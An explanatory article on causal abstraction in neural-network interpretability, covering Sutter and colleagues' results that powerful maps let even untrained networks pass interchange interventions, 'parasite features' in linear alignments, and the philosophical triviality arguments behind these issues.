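Language models come close to meeting the first four assumptions. The first holds because the set of all possible texts is countable, as is the set of all digital images. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the networks behind most language models, almost surely satisfy the second when their weights are random, if one ignores rounding. Other networks may not satisfy it, because ReLU can destroy information. The third can fail in models with very large vocabularies, though in practice these models still seem able to produce every word.

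The theorem covers the swaps researchers use in practice, which take their values from other inputs, including values that result from earlier swaps. It does not cover setting a variable to an arbitrary value.

### A map that works like a lookup table

The proof builds the map layer by layer, but one layer is enough to show the idea. Suppose the algorithm has one intermediate variable, S, and we number the possible inputs. When the network processes input 17, the map translates its activations into the pair (17, 17). The first coordinate is supposed to hold S, and the second everything else. Each coordinate identifies the input, so anyone who knows the algorithm can work out S from the first.

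Now a researcher swaps in the first coordinate from input 42, which gives the pair (42, 17). No input produces this pair without a swap, so the map can translate it back into any activations that the network does not otherwise use. The map is built to return activations from which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm does when S comes from input 42 and everything else from input 17. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. Repeating this for every pair makes every swap succeed.

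A small enough change in the activations leaves the network's answer the same, so uncountably many activations produce each answer. The pairs are only countable, so there are always unused activations available for the map. The fifth assumption is necessary because, when nothing is swapped, translating the activations into coordinates and back changes nothing, so the network must give the right answer without the map.

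A map like this performs the algorithm's computation itself. Constructing it requires knowing the whole network and the correct result of every swap, which Sutter and colleagues call "a form of extreme overfitting". The theorem proves that the map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

### Untrained networks that pass

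To test maps that can be learned in practice, Sutter and colleagues returned to the equality task with two pairs of objects. They trained a network with three layers of 16 neurons to more than 99% accuracy, then tried three kinds of map on it. The simplest picked out individual neurons, the second rotated the activations, and the third was a small reversible neural network, which can bend and stretch the activations as well as rotate them.

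With rotations, the algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the results fitted the earlier layers well, but its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps with the predicted result, fell substantially in the third layer. This drop might suggest that the network works out the two relations early and has merged them by the third layer. With the non-linear map, IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers, so it no longer gave evidence about where the network keeps the relations.

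The same kind of map also worked on untrained networks. For an equality network with random weights, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% in the best of five runs. The theorem does not cover this case, because an untrained network does not solve the task.

The second task was indirect object identification. A typical text introduces Juana and Kristi, then says that Kristi gave something to someone, and the model has to supply "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first. If so, the answer is the second name; otherwise, it is the first. Sutter and colleagues tested this algorithm on Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task, but the non-linear map achieved a perfect IIA on untrained models of every size. The two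 smallest models had a lower IIA after training than before. Sutter and colleagues suggest that their activations had become too alike for the map to extract the necessary information.

A perfect IIA therefore does not show that a model can do the task, let alone how it does it. The complexity of the map needed to reach a high IIA may be more informative. The largest Pythia model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect IIA only as training progressed, and rotations came close only at the end, roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

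This pattern suggests that IIA for rotations reflects something about the model, while IIA for the eight-layer map mostly reflects what the map itself has learned. Sutter and colleagues find this conclusion appealing but say they cannot justify it formally. They also found that IIA for rotations sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, which implies that even a rotation can learn part of the task.

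### The algorithm that stayed near 50%

One algorithm for the equality task copies the first object and then works out the answer in a single step. Its IIA stayed at about 50% with every map, which is chance level for a question with two answers.

The theorem implies that a perfect map should exist if the network meets the assumptions, so Sutter and colleagues looked for the reason they had not found one. The network had not lost information about the first object, since no two inputs produced the same activations in ten samples of 1.28 million inputs each. The map's capacity was too limited. It could memorise 1,000 training examples, with an IIA above 99%, but when it was trained on 1.28 million, its IIA did not exceed 55% even on those examples.

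The distances between activations help explain why this table was hard to learn. In the third layer, the closest inputs with the same two relations were about 45 times closer together than the closest inputs with different relations. Before the network processed them, the ratio was about 2. Training had pushed together inputs with the same relations, so a map has to separate almost identical activations to recover the first object.

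Limiting the map's capacity therefore made the test more informative here. With this limit, the map could find the relations, which are well separated in the network, but not the identity of the first object, which the network barely retained. It is hard to know what limit to set, however, because maps of the same kind could also find the relations in a random network.

### Several algorithms for one network

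More than one explanation can fit a network, even one that solves its task. According to Sutter and colleagues, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) showed that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with different parts of that network.

Some of this variety is harmless. An algorithm that records only whether the first pair matches is a less detailed version of one that records both relations, and both can be true of the same network.

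Other accounts are rivals. Suppose the only shapes are triangles and squares. The answer to the equality task is then "yes" exactly when the number of squares is even. Imagine a network that stores the four shapes and works out from them, in one step, whether the number of squares is even. Consider two algorithms for the same task:

- Algorithm A compares the first shape with the second and the third with the fourth, and answers "yes" if the results agree.
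- Algorithm B compares the first shape with the third and the second with the fourth, and answers "yes" if the results agree.

Both give the right answer for every input. To test A, a researcher can use a map that replaces the first shape with a record of whether it matches the second. The map loses no information, because the record and the second shape together determine the first. Swapping the record between inputs changes the first shape when necessary, and the network then gives the answer that A predicts. With a similar map that records whether the first shape matches the third, the network also passes the test for B.

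The network gets an IIA of 100% for each of these variables, although it never compares any two shapes. The score gives no reason to prefer A to B, or either to the true description. Both maps are non-linear, because whether two shapes match is not a linear function of the shapes, so a researcher who allowed only linear maps would reject both.

### Whether to allow only linear maps

Under causal abstraction, part of the dispute about how a network works therefore becomes a dispute about which map to use, much as the dispute about credit becomes one about the value function under Shapley's axioms. The usual restriction to linear maps excludes the lookup table in the proof.

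One reason for this restriction, which Geiger and colleagues describe and neuroscientists also use, is that if a linear function can read some information, later parts of the system can probably read it easily too. Researchers have used linear maps to find variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and many other tasks. But these studies assume that any variable has a linear form, so their success does not show how many non-linear variables they missed.

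The argument against the restriction is that networks are non-linear functions, so there is no prior reason for them to store everything linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite findings that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. Whether these are exceptions depends on what "linear" means. A linear map can find the plane containing the circle, even though the position on the circle is an angle. Sutter and colleagues also cite an argument that linearity is about whether features add and scale in the ordinary way, which allows a feature to have several dimensions.

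Failing to find a linear representation is weak evidence that none exists. Geiger and colleagues mention a model trained on Othello games, in which one team found a non-linear representation of the board and another found a linear one. Neuroscientists also disagree about linear maps, which some consider too permissive and others too restrictive.

Sutter and colleagues call this the "non-linear representation dilemma". Researchers may miss a real variable if they allow only linear maps, but may find variables that are not there if they allow more powerful ones. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe the variable is linear. Otherwise, they see no alternative to studying the trade-off between a map's complexity and its accuracy.

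Researchers had already met this problem with probes, which are classifiers trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn the task itself, so its success may reveal little about the network. Proposed remedies included testing how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels and weighing its accuracy against its complexity, but Sutter and colleagues say the debate was never resolved. Causal abstraction seemed more promising because it also tests what happens when someone changes the activations. The results for untrained models show that a powerful enough map can make this test uninformative too.

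### The dispute over swapped subspaces

Limiting the maps to linear ones does not remove the problem. Makelov and colleagues (2024) argued that swapping activations along a single direction can create an "interpretability illusion". *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the illusion needs two directions at right angles, one that separates the inputs by some variable but does not affect the output, and another that can change the output but is normally inactive.

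For example, suppose the first direction is −1 or 1, depending on the input, and the second is always 0. A base input has activations (−1, 0) and a source input has (1, 0). If a researcher replaces the base's component along the diagonal between the two directions with the source's, the base's activations become (0, 1). The second direction is now active, so the output changes. It looks as if the network uses the variable to choose its output, although the second direction normally carries no information about the variable.

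Wu and colleagues (2024) replied that a swap can be faithful even if it involves a direction that the rest of the network ignores. The direction in which a network stores a variable need not be perpendicular to the directions that later layers ignore, so swapping the variable can move the activations partly along ignored directions even though the representation is genuine. According to Sutter, Minder and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also argued that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating a swap and depend on how one defines causation.

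The example above shows that a swap can succeed through a route the network does not normally use. But an ignored direction is not enough to identify such cases, because genuine representations can involve one too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues propose checking instead whether the two directions have any causal connection when the network runs normally.

### Linking gender to verb number

They call the result a parasite feature. It joins a discriminative direction, which separates the inputs into two groups, to a steering direction, which changes the output. Unlike the directions in the illusions of Makelov and colleagues, these two may both serve other purposes in the network, and they need not be at right angles.

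Their main example is an implausible algorithm for English that uses a singular verb if the subject of a sentence is male and a plural verb if the subject is female. A competent model writes "is" after both "the man next to the counter" and "the woman next to the counter".

Suppose the activations include two numbers. The first, g, is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and has no effect on the verb. The second, n, makes the verb plural when it is positive, and it is −3 for every singular subject. A linear map can rewrite g and n as g and n − 2g without losing any information. The researcher then swaps g from the sentence about the woman into the sentence about the man:

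1. In the man's sentence, g is −1 and n is −3, so n − 2g is −1.
2. The swap changes g to 1 and leaves n − 2g at −1.
3. Translating back gives n = −1 + 2 = 1, so the model writes "are".

Gender now appears to control the verb, but only because the map's second coordinate, n − 2g, includes g. If g rises while that coordinate is held fixed, n must rise too.

A rotation could not do this with the same numbers. It has to read and write along the same direction, so it can move n by at most half the difference in g. That would raise n only from −3 to −2, leaving the verb singular. A general linear map can read along one direction and write along another, as strongly as necessary. But a rotation would also succeed if the activations separated men from women more widely. If the values of g were −4 and 4, it could raise n to 1.

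Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove a general theorem with three conditions: there is a discriminative direction, there is a steering direction, and the two groups are far enough apart along the discriminative direction relative to the spread within each group. Under these conditions, a linear map can make a swap change the output when it crosses between groups but not when it stays within one. A second theorem gives stricter conditions under which rotations have the same problem.

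The first theorem also requires the network's ordinary outputs to agree with the algorithm already, a condition its assumptions omit. Swapping a value between a sentence and itself changes nothing, so the model still outputs "is" for the woman, while the algorithm predicts "are". The gender algorithm therefore passes every swap between a man and a woman but fails the full definition of causal abstraction. Checking the model's ordinary outputs would be enough to reject it.

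The experiments used real models and measured how much a swap raised the odds of the predicted verb relative to the original one. Each map was a rotation followed by a linear map on two of the new coordinates, so it was only slightly more flexible than a rotation alone. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, gender had a strong effect on the verb with these maps and a weaker one with rotations. In Qwen2-1.5B, swaps in the best layer multiplied the odds by about 17 with these maps and by about 8 with rotations.

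In GPT-2 Medium, rotations and the more flexible maps both multiplied the odds by roughly 12. Rotations may therefore find parasite features too, although Sutter, Yao and colleagues leave the cause of this result open.

Another experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and short reviews, such as one describing a concert as impressive and rewarding. The model should judge sentiment from the adjectives, but a trained map let the topic control the label. For example, copying the topic "food" into a favourable concert review made the model more likely to label it negative. Swaps between topics multiplied the odds of the intended label by 37 on average. The test reviews used nouns and adjectives absent from training, so the map had not just memorised particular words.

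To recognise such cases, Sutter, Yao and colleagues plotted the two coordinates that the linear part of the map acts on. They moved inputs to points all over this plane and recorded how the output changed. For the gender algorithm, sentences about men and women lay apart along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other. In the same plot for the real rule that a plural subject takes a plural verb, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

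The plot is useful evidence but not a complete test. The definition of a parasite feature requires the two directions to be causally independent, which Sutter, Yao and colleagues explain only informally. One sign of independence they suggest is that the directions concern unrelated concepts, such as gender and number. Another is that moving along one direction does not affect how the other steers the output. They consider either sign sufficient in general but not necessary.

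### A plausible algorithm for carrying the one

The gender algorithm is harmless because no one would believe it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues also examined a two-digit addition algorithm that researchers had seriously proposed in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It adds the ones digits, adds the tens digits, and records in a separate variable whether to carry a one.

Adding 27 + 64 requires a carry and adding 18 + 11 does not, so replacing the first sum's carry variable with the second's should change the first answer from 91 to 81. Llama 3.1 8B gets more than 99% of these sums right. Earlier work had failed to find the carry variable with rotations, but the slightly more flexible maps succeeded. A researcher could easily take this as a discovery, since the algorithm is sensible and matches the model's answers both with and without swaps.

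Three pieces of evidence suggest that the variable was a parasite feature. The first is that its plot had the same crossed diagonals as the plot for gender.

The second comes from editing the model's activations to remove the plane that the map had found. If the model used this plane to carry the one, removing it should have caused errors in many of the sums that need a carry.

| What the researchers removed | Accuracy on two-digit sums |
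|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.1% |
| The plane found by the map | 98.8% |
| A random plane (average of ten) | 99.12% |

The model clearly does not depend on this plane to add. But the drop is slightly larger than the variation between random planes (standard deviation 0.13 percentage points), so the plane may matter a little. Sutter, Yao and colleagues also note that language models can compensate for missing parts, so a small drop does not prove that a part is normally unused.

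Third, the same method could make the carry variable change the answer by other amounts. With a target of 7 instead of 10, swapping "no carry" into 27 + 64 should give 84. The maps achieved at least 96.6% accuracy for every target from 1 to 9. No one thinks the model uses the carry to add 7, so the maps are flexible enough to produce such results whether or not the variable is real.

This is a strong reason to distrust the result for 10, but it does not prove the result is spurious, because a real carry variable would pass the same test. The model may also store a carry variable in a non-linear form that these maps cannot detect. The experiments therefore weaken one piece of evidence for the algorithm, but they do not show that the model doesn't use it.

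Two obvious safeguards would not reliably catch a parasite feature. The first is to require a unique alignment, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues point out that the only alignment between an algorithm and a network could still be parasitic. The second is to check whether a swap produces activations unlike any the network normally has. The activations after a swap can look ordinary, because the steering direction may be active for other inputs. In the worked example, the sentence about one man ends up with a positive n, just like a sentence about several men.

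### Implementation and prediction

Philosophers faced a similar problem before anyone applied causal abstraction to neural networks. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 gave what are now called triviality arguments. Suppose a physical system implements a program whenever we can match its successive states with the program's. A rock warming in the sun passes through a series of states, so we can match its first state with the program's first, its second with the second, and so on. By this definition, the rock implements the program.

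David Chalmers replied that a system implements a program only if, beyond producing a matching sequence, its parts have causal relations that mirror the program's. The match must therefore also hold for things that could have happened but did not. Geiger and colleagues use causal abstraction to make this idea precise. The theorem of Sutter, Minder and colleagues shows that causal requirements are not enough if we can choose the parts freely. The lookup table assigns whatever meaning makes the match succeed under swaps, just as the labels do for the rock.

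Geiger and colleagues define implementation relative to a suitable class of maps, and hold that the choice of class should depend on what we want from a computational explanation. They argue that the most productive way to study these issues is through generalisation and prediction. On this view, it may be easy to show that a network implements an algorithm under some map, but a good explanation must also let us predict something about cases we have not yet examined.

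Geiger and colleagues give a reason not to prefer whichever algorithm fits a network best. They imagine a network that performs the equality task almost perfectly but treats one pair of different objects as the same. An algorithm that includes this mistake would fit the network exactly. The simpler algorithm, which always compares the objects correctly, fits slightly less well, but it lets us say that the network has misrepresented the pair, which helps explain its wrong answer. Geiger and colleagues suggest that simpler algorithms may also be more useful for prediction.

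They also list conditions for saying that part of a system represents something. It must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information for the task, and it must be possible for the representation to be wrong. In the gender example, the activations carry information about gender, but the model does not use it to choose the verb. A parasite feature can make a swap succeed even when the model does not use the information, so a successful swap does not prove use.

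Requiring a map to generalise excludes more or less depending on what counts as a new case. Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested a learned map for indirect object identification on sentences with names that were not in its training data, and IIA was low, which supports their view that generalisation can help to separate understanding from memorisation. But the map that linked topic to sentiment worked on new words, and the maps for the carry variable worked on new sums. Testing swaps on fresh examples of the same kind can therefore expose a lookup table but miss a parasite feature.

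A more demanding test is to predict the result of a kind of experiment that the map's training did not involve. Removing the plane from the addition model was such a test, because the maps were trained to make swaps succeed, which did not ensure that the model needed the plane to add. If the model carried the one in that plane, removing the plane should have greatly reduced accuracy, but accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points.
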